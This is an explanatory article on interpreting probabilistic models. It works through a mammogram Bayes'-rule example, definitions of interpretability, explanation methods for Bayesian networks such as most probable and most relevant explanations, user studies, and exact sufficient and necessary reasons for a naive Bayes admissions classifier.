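# Interpreting probabilistic machine learning models, and what an explanation can guarantee

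## Probabilistic models and what it means to interpret one

A probabilistic model describes a situation mathematically and outputs a probability, or a set of probabilities spread over several possible answers. Weather forecasts, spam filters, credit scores and language models mostly work this way. For example, a weather program reports a 30% chance of rain, and a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Interpreting such a model means working out what its parts stand for, how it arrives at its numbers, and what a person can safely conclude from them. Doctors, lenders, courts and regulators ask for explanations partly for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is fit for its use. How much assurance an explanation gives them depends on what it explains.

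### A medical test in three numbers

Breast cancer screening gives a model small enough to write out in full. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, assume for illustration that 1% of the women screened have cancer, that a mammogram comes back positive for 90% of the women who have it, and that it also comes back positive for 9% of the women who don't. Those three numbers settle how often every combination of disease and result should occur. Per 1,000 women, rounded:

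| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |

Dividing each of the four inner cells by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of the variables' values. These probabilities add up to 1.

A woman with a positive result wants to know something the three starting numbers don't state directly, namely how likely she is to have cancer now that the result is in. Statisticians call this the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

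P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive)
= (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

In counts, 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer. After a negative result the posterior drops to about 0.1%.

The full table is a generative model, because it describes how the data could have arisen. A computer can use it to simulate patients, randomly drawing whether each one has cancer and then her test result. A discriminative model contains only the probability of the answer given the input, which here means two numbers, 9% after a positive test and 0.1% after a negative one. The difference matters when the share of patients with cancer changes. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same test on women of whom 10% have cancer. The staff can update the cancer rate in the generative model and get a new posterior of about 53% after a positive test. The discriminative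 model has no cancer rate to update, and nothing in it shows that the 9% is out of date.

Some variables in a model can be observed, such as whether a patient has cancer, which a biopsy can confirm. Many models also contain latent variables, which are never observed and must be inferred from the data, such as the "topic" of a newspaper article. A later section covers identifiability, the problem of whether the data determine these hidden parts uniquely.

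To turn a posterior into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the probability at or above which the answer becomes "yes". A clinic that recalls every woman at 5% or more will recall all 98 women with positive results. If it sets the threshold at 10%, it will recall nobody, whatever the mammogram result.

A posterior is also unhelpful if it is systematically wrong. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among many women with a posterior of 9%, about 9 in 100 have cancer. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that ignores the mammogram and assigns 1% to every woman is also perfectly calibrated in this population, but it gives a doctor no new information about any of them.

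People badly misread even a model this simple. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the posterior after a positive mammogram at 70–80%, when the right answer on that study's figures was 7.8%. Stating the numbers as counts of people helps. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which performance on such problems averaged about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities. Among 577 final-year medical students, Feufel and colleagues found 36% correct on a problem stated in probabilities and 68% on one stated in counts, rising to 64% and 89% after an hour's training. Some of the gap between formats may come from the problems themselves, since one was about mushrooms and the other about choir members. The evidence for the gain from training is stronger, because students answered the same questions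 before and after.

### Structure, computation and single predictions

Understanding the mammogram model can mean understanding its structure, its computation, or one of its predictions. The structure is which variables the model contains, which depend on which, and with what probabilities. The computation is the multiplying, adding and dividing that turn "positive" into 9%. Understanding a prediction means knowing why this woman's figure is only 9% when the test catches 90% of cancers. It is that low because healthy women outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true positives. The physicians who answered 70–80% may well have known the structure, but they lacked the computation and so didn't understand the prediction.

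Researchers who work on Bayesian networks (graphs of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable) use a slightly different division. Lacave and Díez (2002) separated explanation of the model, of the reasoning and of the evidence. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) adopts their division, and Nielsen and Pellet (2012) use the same three categories in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*. Explaining the evidence means using the other variables to account for what somebody observed. For a positive mammogram, the most likely explanation is a false alarm in a healthy woman, by 89 to 9. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, add explanation of decisions, which involves the threshold.

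Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for a grasp of a model's inner workings and "explainability" for connecting those workings to knowledge of the subject. They note that interpretability without explainability is common. In their example, researchers can inspect the features learned by a convolutional layer, a component of many image-recognition networks, and still struggle to relate them to anything physically meaningful. Interpretability in this sense also doesn't depend on the model being right. Newton's law of gravitation, which they count as both interpretable and explainable, is just as interpretable with a gravitational constant of 1.0 as with the real one. Similarly, the mammogram model would be just as readable if somebody had typed 50% for the prevalence.

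### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and reason about. A post-hoc explanation of a prediction comes from a separate method applied afterward, usually because the model itself is too large or too secret to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use interpretable models, mainly because of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

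Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would completely misdescribe how the first model makes its predictions. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system widely used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

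Rudin also argues more broadly that no explanation can be wholly faithful, because one that was would equal the model and could replace it. This is true of explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not of explanations in general. For example, "Her test was positive, and at a threshold of 5% that alone is enough to recall her" is entirely faithful, even though it leaves out most of the mammogram model. The section after next covers exact explanations of this kind, called sufficient reasons.

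*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that make a model readable and that people tend to lump together. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it, for instance well enough to prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

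No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The intuitive meaning of a weight can also be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

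Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, turn the three properties into levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. They also change the meaning of algorithmic transparency from understanding the training to understanding how the model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts this second meaning, so readers should check which one a writer intends.

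Barredo Arrieta and colleagues place a Bayesian model at the top level only if its intended audience can directly understand the variables and the statistical relationships among them. With too many variables, people have to break the relationships into smaller pieces to analyse them. With more still, even the pieces are too complex to analyse without mathematical tools. For example, a joint distribution over 20 yes-or-no variables has 2^20 cells, a little over a million. A Bayesian network in which each variable has at most three parents needs no more than 20 × 8 = 160 numbers to specify a distribution over the same variables, but that is still far more than anyone can combine in their head, even if each number is meaningful.

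### A definition by four symmetries

Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Ten years later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that existing definitions still provide no way to test for it. In January 2026, they proposed defining interpretable models as the subclass of probabilistic models that satisfy four symmetries. A probabilistic model takes an input and returns a distribution over answers. A symmetry here is a property that stays the same under a transformation, as a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

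Inference equivariance means the user can correctly predict the model's output. Information invariance means a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the answer. Concept-closure invariance means the model's variables mean the same as the words the user attaches to them. Structural invariance means the model belongs to a family of functions the user can reason with.

Inference equivariance is the core of the proposal. Write m for the model, h for the user's mental model, and τ for the translation from the model's terms into the user's. The condition is that, for every input x,

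τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

so that running the model and translating the answer gives the same result as translating the input and reasoning it through.

The remaining symmetries address difficulties in checking this. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, which is too many to check. The symmetries therefore require a smaller summary of the input, chosen so that the original input adds no further information once the summary is known. Translations can also be wrong, as when "black" is translated into French as "un" instead of "noir". And a user who predicts outputs correctly may still not know how the model behaves inside, so the symmetries also require a familiar family of functions. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose probability depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can think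 only in weighted sums cannot represent it, but a researcher who can also handle a sum that bends at a certain point can, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher.

The definition therefore depends on the chosen user for the vocabulary of concepts, the translation, and the kinds of function this person can reason with, which are "assumed to be given". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a forerunner of the proposal, had already made interpretability relative to a user and a matter of degree. This relativity is not a defect in itself, but real users are hard to characterize. The mammogram model counts as interpretable for anyone whose available mental models include Bayes' rule, because the definition requires only that a matching mental model be available to the user. A doctor may have one available and still answer 75%. Users also change, as when an hour's training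 moved many medical students from wrong answers to right ones. Certifying a model as interpretable for particular people would therefore require evidence about those people.

Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that their four symmetries are sufficient, but they have not proved it. They answer the objection that properties such as simplicity have no agreed formal definition by saying that further symmetries can be added to the framework if needed. That's a fair answer, but in giving it they concede that the list may be incomplete.

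### Four claims an explanation might support

A readable model, or a faithful explanation of a model, might support a claim about how the model behaves, what the data show, how the world works, or whether its reader will make better decisions. These claims need different evidence, but people easily move from one to another.

The shift from explaining the model to explaining the data is the hardest to notice. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They applied two versions of feature attribution, a technique that divides a prediction among the inputs. One version gave body mass index a score of zero, since the model never uses it. The other gave it substantial credit, since it is correlated with inputs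 the model does use. Neither score is a mistake. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation true to the lender's model, while a biologist looking for genes that matter wants one true to the data and has no special interest in any particular model. People without access to the model can't choose between the two. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that uses only data and predictions, so its attributions can only aim to be true to the data.

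Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. Their example is a neural network that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. Averaging its predictions over pupils with the same grade in Portuguese shows how grades in the two subjects are associated. The estimate is fairly reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but much less so outside that range, where there are few pupils. Whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade is a causal question, which no analysis of this kind can answer without further assumptions.

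Only experiments on people can settle whether readers decide better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports several, and its material shows how a claim about the model can be true when the other claims are false. Members of the public estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. (It predicts a price rather than a probability, but that doesn't affect the example.) Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. In the formula, each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price.

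The $350,000 figure exactly describes how the model's prediction changes with each extra bathroom. It describes the data poorly for odd layouts. The regression ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and its prediction for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms was much too high. Nothing in the regression shows that an owner who fits in another bathroom will get $350,000 more. Seeing the formula didn't improve decisions either. Participants who saw the formula for a two-input version were better at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary flats they followed its useful predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-input version. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who saw a formula corrected the inflated prediction less than those who didn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical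 American levels.

Later experiments qualify this result. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula got better at correcting its errors. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a line of text pointing out that a flat had an unusual layout, without giving more detail about the model, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. They suggest that the formula had overloaded people and drawn their attention away from the flat.

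## Explaining a diagnosis in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network extends the arithmetic of the mammogram model, which has one disease and one test, to many diseases, causes and findings. The usual teaching example is a chest clinic that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter invented in 1988. In Derks and de Waal's version, a patient arrives short of breath and worries about lung cancer, but bronchitis or tuberculosis could also be responsible. Smoking makes bronchitis and lung cancer more likely, and a recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. An X-ray can show that something is wrong but can't distinguish tuberculosis from cancer.

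The network has eight yes-or-no variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* gives these probabilities:

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 1% |
| Smoking | none | 50% |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia | 5% after a visit, otherwise 1% |
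| Lung cancer | smoking | 10% for smokers, 1% for others |
| Bronchitis | smoking | 60% for smokers, 30% for others |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | tuberculosis, lung cancer | 100% with either disease, otherwise 0% |
| Abnormal X-ray | tuberculosis or cancer | 98% if yes, 5% if no |
| Shortness of breath | tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis | 90% with both, 80% with bronchitis only, 70% with tuberculosis or cancer only, 10% with neither |

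Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete combination, so 18 numbers settle the probabilities of all 256 combinations.

Evidence can change probabilities along the arrows or against them. Before the doctor knows anything about the patient, the probability of lung cancer is 5.5%. If the doctor learns that the patient smokes, it rises to 10%. If the doctor instead sees only an abnormal X-ray, it rises to 49%, and the probability of tuberculosis rises from 1% to 9%.

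If a further test shows that he has tuberculosis, that fully accounts for the X-ray, and the probability of lung cancer drops from 49% back to 5.5%. Researchers call this explaining away. Tuberculosis doesn't protect against cancer, and the two diseases are independent in this network until somebody observes an effect they share. If the test had ruled out tuberculosis, the probability of lung cancer would have risen slightly, to 53%.

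### Three ways to explain a finding

There are three main ways to pick the values that account for a finding, where e is the evidence:

- The most probable explanation (MPE) is the single most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables, given e.
- The maximum a posteriori assignment (MAP) is the most probable combination for a set of variables that the user chooses, such as the diseases.
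- The most relevant explanation (MRE) can use any subset of the chosen variables. It is the partial combination x with the highest generalised Bayes factor, P(e | x) / P(e | not x).

For the breathless patient, the MPE is that he smokes, has bronchitis, doesn't have lung cancer or tuberculosis, hasn't been to Asia and would have a normal X-ray. This combination has a probability of 46%. Derks and de Waal point out that the trip and the X-ray seem irrelevant to his breathing. The MAP for the three diseases is bronchitis without the other two, with a probability of 76%. The MRE is just bronchitis, with a factor of 6.1, compared with 2.0 for lung cancer and 1.8 for tuberculosis.

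The most probable explanation (MPE) can be misleading as well as long. Suppose a patient might have diseases A and B, and the posterior probability is 0.40 for both, 0.25 for B alone and 0.35 for neither. The MPE is that the patient has both diseases. But A is absent in the other two cases, so the probability that the patient doesn't have A is 0.60. The MPE gives the most likely combination of diseases, but a doctor deciding whether to treat A needs to know how likely A is, with or without B.

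*Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) describes a small diabetes network in which the most probable explanation (MPE) for high blood sugar is a recent meal, healthy insulin-producing cells and no diabetes. A doctor who sees only the MPE can't tell how likely diabetes is, or even whether its probability is below 50%.

The best joint story can also change when a modeller adds detail. In an example that *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* takes from Shimony, a Mr Smith goes hiking on his holiday if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he isn't. Given that he survives the holiday, the best story is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller splits "hiking" into 100 identical trails, each trail gets a hundredth of the probability, and the best story becomes that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, at about 15%, although he is still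 84% likely to have been healthy. The MRE is "healthy" in both versions. If Mr Smith dies, though, splitting the trails changes the MRE from "unhealthy and hiking" to "unhealthy".

The generalised Bayes factor can mislead unless the posterior is reported with it. It equals the posterior odds of an explanation divided by its prior odds, so it measures how much the evidence raised the odds. An explanation can therefore have a high factor and still be improbable. For a positive mammogram, the factor for cancer is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10, which makes cancer the MRE, while the MPE is a healthy woman with a false alarm, at 91%. Both answers are correct, but a patient who heard only "the most relevant explanation is cancer" would be badly misinformed.

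It also measures statistical association, whether or not there is a causal link. When Derks and de Waal rank explanations for shortness of breath, "smoker with an abnormal X-ray" scores 1.8, although an abnormal X-ray result does not cause shortness of breath.

### The circuit example

The main worked example in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* is an electric circuit with four gates, A, B, C and D. A working gate is open and blocks the current, and a defective one is closed. The prior probabilities of a defect are 1.6%, 10%, 15% and 10%. Current can reach the output through A alone, or through B followed by either C or D. The connections occasionally fail too. An engineer finds current at the output and wants to know why.

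| Explanation | Prior | Posterior | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C defective | 1.5% | 39.4% | 42.6 |
| B and C defective, A and D working | 1.3% | 34.7% | 39.6 |
| A defective | 1.6% | 39.1% | 39.4 |
| B and D defective | 1.0% | 26.6% | 35.9 |
| B defective | 10% | 64.9% | 16.7 |
| D working | 90% | 69.9% | 0.3 |

Ranking single-gate explanations by posterior would put "D working" first, which is useless because observing current made it less likely. The MAP for the four gates, in the second row, correctly includes B and C but doesn't show that the states of A and D hardly matter. Ranking by P(e | x) alone ignores the priors and wrongly picks all four gates defective, because current is then almost certain.

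The MRE is "B and C defective". Adding that A and D work lowers the factor. This follows from a theorem that if the evidence has made an explanation more probable, adding a variable with no further bearing on the evidence always lowers the explanation's factor. The method also handles explaining away. A defect in A has a factor of 39.4 by itself, but only 1.03 once the engineer knows that B and C are defective.

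The top explanation scores only slightly higher than the next, so the paper recommends listing several explanations and leaving out any that have a better-scoring subset or superset. That leaves B and C, A alone, and B and D. None of the three has a probability above 50%. An engineer who can test only one gate should probably start with B, which has a 65% probability of being faulty, but the list doesn't show this directly. The paper's case for the MRE also rests on small examples like this one, in which its authors judged which answer was intuitive and didn't test the method on users.

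### Which finding moved the probability

A doctor may be more interested in why the computer puts the probability of lung cancer at 53% than in a story about the patient. This calls for an explanation of the reasoning. In the chest clinic example, the abnormal X-ray raised the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 49%, multiplying the odds by 16.4. Ruling out tuberculosis then raised it to 53%, multiplying the odds by 1.2.

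In the opposite order, ruling out tuberculosis leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, and the X-ray then multiplies the odds of cancer by 19.6. The total change is the same, but each finding's share of it depends on the order.

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) deal with such interactions by estimating how much each path through the network from the evidence shifts the target. If the combined effect of two paths is roughly the product of their separate effects, their program presents the paths separately. Otherwise it joins them. Templates then turn each step into a sentence. For the patient above, the resulting explanation is that the abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer much more likely.

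These explanations are only partly faithful. Sevilla and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by their path effects with those from a standard inference algorithm, on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the method usually gets the order right, but it tends to overstate how strong the arguments are.

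An explanation can also cover the decision. Derks and de Waal describe the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stay the same after learning the values of unknown variables. Suppose the clinic does a biopsy whenever lung cancer is at least 40% likely. Given only an abnormal X-ray, the probability of cancer is 49%, so the patient gets a biopsy. If he turns out to smoke, the probability rises to 65%, and if he doesn't, it falls to 14%. Given the X-ray, he is 69% likely to be a smoker, so the same-decision probability is 69%. Asking whether he smokes therefore has a 31% chance of sparing him the biopsy.

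### Do people understand these explanations?

Few studies have tested how well people understand explanations of Bayesian networks, and most are small. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people from various professions a network about a homicide, along with four kinds of explanation. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks. Participants found the bare network and a method based on scenarios easiest to understand. Eleven voted a table with several levels of detail the most confusing, and 13 couldn't draw a conclusion from it. The homicide network came from the work that introduced the scenario method, which may have favoured that method. The study also measured only whether people felt they understood.

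Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people with backgrounds in computer science and engineering and analysed data from 21. Each participant saw two chest-clinic cases with three kinds of explanation. The path method averaged 4.1 on a five-point scale for how well the explanation helped them understand the change in probability. A bare statement of the old and new probabilities averaged 3.2, as did an older method that sorts findings into supporting and non-supporting. The path method also received 27 of 41 votes for the most helpful explanation. But it wasn't significantly easier to follow than the bare statement.

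The largest study, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín's *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, gave 124 people online a short introduction and a five-question quiz. About 85% correctly answered that evidence can affect variables against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% could identify an example of a node. Each participant then saw a case from a car insurance network. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction without an explanation, and then rated the path explanation.

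Most participants said the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust. These ratings probably overstate the public's understanding, because they come from the 88 people left after Babakov and colleagues removed others, including 25 who scored below four on the quiz. Some people noticed that words and numbers didn't match. The text for one path described the evidence as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage, while the diagram showed the full jump to 55.3%. Others asked where the initial probabilities came from, which no explanation of the reasoning can show.

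Explaining away lowers the probability of lung cancer from 49% back to 5.5%, but Babakov and colleagues left it out of their introduction because they thought it might be too difficult for the general public. There is some evidence that people underuse it. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), human participants explained away less strongly than GPT-4o and Claude did.

Feufel and colleagues measured whether medical students reasoned better after reading an explanation, but none of the three user studies measured this. Higher trust in a network is a good result only if the network is trustworthy. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* treats the best way to explain a network's results to clinicians as an open question that needs prospective clinical studies.

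### Networks with hundreds of variables

In a large network, each probability table may still be readable, but an explanation that assigns a value to every target variable becomes nearly worthless. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2009) note in *Most Relevant Explanation* that with tens or hundreds of target variables, even the best assignment may have a probability of around one in a million. Path explanations also work less well in large networks, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend theirs for networks of around 20 variables.

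What people can still do is put precise questions to the network. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, provide a language for this. Users can request a probability or a most probable assignment, check whether a probability passes a threshold, check whether two variables are independent, and combine such checks with "and" and "not". They can also change a table entry inside a query without editing the model. Applied to the chest clinic, a reviewer could check this property:

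P(lung cancer = yes | X-ray = abnormal) ≥ 0.4

The biopsy rule satisfies the property at a probability of 49%. If the reviewer changes the X-ray's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% within the query, the probability drops to 34% and the property fails.

With exact inference, an answer of this kind is a guarantee about the model, but only for the properties somebody thought to check. It doesn't guarantee that the 5% was right. The independence check is also limited because it uses only the arrows. If the arrows imply that two variables are independent, that holds whatever numbers the tables contain, but the check can miss independence that results from particular numbers.

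Nicoletti and colleagues tested their program on networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. The largest, MUNIN, is used to diagnose neuromuscular diseases. The program computed exact individual probabilities for MUNIN in under a second and took 152 seconds to find the most probable values of two variables. The exact method ran out of memory when computing the MPE. Sampling finished in about two minutes, but it gives only statistical guarantees and can perform poorly on rare events. The next section covers compiling a classifier into logic to get exact answers about its decisions.

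### Arrows learned from data

The chest clinic's arrows came from medical knowledge, but many networks get theirs from an algorithm that searches for a structure to fit the data, and the result may be wrong. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard algorithms come close to the true structure on small networks but do much worse on medium and large ones. On a benchmark called Hailfinder, one algorithm's network differed from the true one by 72 missing, extra or reversed arrows. Adding a language model's suggestions reduced this to about 64. A language model alone reproduced the chest-clinic network perfectly, though it may have memorised such a famous example.

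Even a network that fits the data perfectly can have arrows that don't represent causes, as Babakov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, we can reverse the arrow from smoking to lung cancer in the chest clinic network, giving lung cancer a prior of 5.5% and making smoking 91% likely with cancer and 48% likely without it. Apart from rounding, the new network assigns the same probability to every combination of the eight variables. Every posterior, MPE and Bayes factor in this section therefore stays the same, and no amount of observational data on these variables alone could show which network is right. The two networks differ only in their predictions about interventions. If everyone stopped smoking, lung cancer would fall to 1% according to the original network but stay at 5.5% according to the reversed one.

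## An admissions classifier whose decisions can be explained exactly

A Bayesian network becomes a classifier when somebody chooses one variable to predict and sets a decision threshold. Its output is then only "yes" or "no", and in a small network a person can check that output for every possible input. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use an invented university admissions classifier to show how this leads to exact explanations. It predicts whether an applicant merits a place from four yes-or-no features:

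| Feature | Share of applicants who merit a place and have it | Share of other applicants who have it |
|---|---|---|
| W: has work experience | 96% | 10% |
| F: is applying for the first time | 70% | 20% |
| E: passed the entrance exam | 40% | 15% |
| G: has good enough grades | 97% | 11% |

The prior probability of meriting a place is 0.30, and the classifier admits anyone whose posterior probability is at least 0.50. It is a naive Bayes classifier, so the only arrows in its network run from the predicted variable to the features. This implies, for example, that among applicants who merit a place, those with good grades are no more likely than the others to have passed the exam.

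Take an applicant with work experience and good grades who has applied before and failed the exam. Bayes' rule needs two products, one for each answer:

merits a place: 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.050285
doesn't: 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.005236

The posterior is 0.050285 / (0.050285 + 0.005236) ≈ 0.9057, so she gets in. The same sum for all 16 possible applicants gives this table:

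| | Neither F nor E | E only | F only | F and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither W nor G | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0060 |
| G only | 0.0426 | 0.1438 | 0.2933 | 0.6105 |
| W only | 0.0354 | 0.1218 | 0.2552 | 0.5642 |
| W and G | 0.9057 | 0.9732 | 0.9890 | 0.9971 |

Six of the 16 reach the threshold.

### Sufficient reasons

Suppose an applicant has all four features. Her posterior is 0.9971, but she may not have needed all four to be admitted. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of her feature values that guarantees the decision whatever her other values are. "Minimal" means that dropping any value would break the guarantee.

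Each feature in this classifier raises the probability when it is present, so we can test a set of features by checking only the worst case, an applicant who has those features and no others. With W and G alone, the posterior is 0.9057, so the two together are sufficient. Neither is sufficient by itself (W gives 0.0354 and G gives 0.0426), so "W and G" is a sufficient reason.

There are two more. W, F and E together give 0.5642 even with bad grades, and F, E and G give 0.6105 even without work experience. Removing any feature from either set takes the worst case below 0.50. Every other set of features that guarantees admission contains one of these three, so the list is complete:

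- W and G
- W, F and E
- F, E and G

Shih and colleagues called these prime-implicant explanations, after a term in logic. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call them sufficient reasons, and other researchers call them abductive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth also define the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Here it is "W and G, or W, F and E, or F, E and G". A university that gave the applicant only "W and G" would be telling her the truth, but she might wrongly conclude that the exam could never have mattered.

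### Necessary reasons and counterfactuals

Rejected applicants usually want to know what would have got them in. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) defines a necessary reason as a minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay the same. It shows that this is what other researchers call a contrastive explanation.

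For the applicant with all four features, no single change leads to rejection, but losing any of five pairs does: W and G, W and F, W and E, F and G, or E and G. Losing F and E doesn't, because she still has W and G. A change overturns a decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason, so each necessary reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each sufficient reason. The same relationship holds in reverse, so a program that has a complete list of either kind of reason can derive the other.

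(The term has changed its meaning. In Darwiche and Hirth's paper, a decision has a necessary reason only if it has exactly one sufficient reason, and this applicant would have none.)

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Darwiche and Ji show that with yes-or-no features, the counterfactuals that change the fewest features correspond exactly to the shortest necessary reasons. For example, one first-time applicant has work experience but failed the exam and has bad grades. Her posterior is 0.2552, and the only sufficient reason for rejecting her is "failed exam and bad grades". Passing the exam would have raised her posterior to 0.5642, and good grades would have raised it to 0.9890, so either change alone would have got her admitted.

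Both counterfactuals are correct about the application she made, but only improving her grades will help her with the next one. If she passes the exam and applies again next year, she will no longer be a first-time applicant, and her posterior will be 0.1218. If she improves her grades instead, it will be 0.9057, even if she fails the exam again.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a form of counterfactual that would expose this problem. It lists the features to change, their new values, and the features that must stay as they are, and it guarantees the new decision whatever values the other features take. For this applicant, the two versions are "improve your grades and keep your work experience" and "pass the exam, keep your work experience and remain a first-time applicant", the second of which she can't do. The method finds the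 features to hold fixed by computing a sufficient reason for the new decision. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these counterfactuals generally needed no more changes than those from popular methods, which guarantee the result for only a single altered input.

A necessary reason identifies which features to change to reverse a decision, but if those features have three or more possible values, somebody still has to work out what to change them to. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a classifier rejects an applicant with a low SAT score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. "Medium grades and failed essay" is a necessary reason for the rejection. Changing these to high grades and a passed essay reverses the decision, but changing them to low grades and a passed essay doesn't.

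### What a sufficient reason guarantees

Write f(x) for the decision on an applicant x, so that f(x) = 1 if the posterior is at least 0.50 and 0 otherwise. A set z of her feature values is a sufficient reason if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on z

and no smaller part of z has this property. For "W and G", the guarantee is that this classifier, with these tables and this threshold, admits every possible applicant who has work experience and good grades. It involves no sampling or approximation, and it holds for inputs that nobody has ever submitted.

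An exact explanation of a decision doesn't depend on the probabilities being right, so it can't be evidence that they are. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) shows how to calculate how far a prior can move before any decision changes. In its example, a network combines the results of three pregnancy tests, with a prior of 0.87 and a decision threshold of 0.90. The prior could be anything from 0.684 to just under 0.970 without changing any decision. For the admissions classifier, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.249 to 0.508. If half of all applicants merited a place, rather than the 30% the classifier assumes, its posteriors would be badly off, but correcting the prior wouldn't change any of the 16 decisions or their sufficient reasons.

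The guarantee also assumes the threshold of 0.50, and the explanation doesn't show whether that was a sensible choice. Any threshold above 0.2933 and up to 0.5642 leads to the same decisions. At 0.60, the classifier would reject an applicant who has W, F and E but bad grades, so "W, F and E" would no longer be a sufficient reason.

The three reasons also ensure different minimum levels of confidence, which the explanations don't state. "W and G" ensures a posterior of at least 0.9057, while "W, F and E" ensures only 0.5642. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that such explanations guarantee only the predicted class, and extends them to cover the model's confidence.

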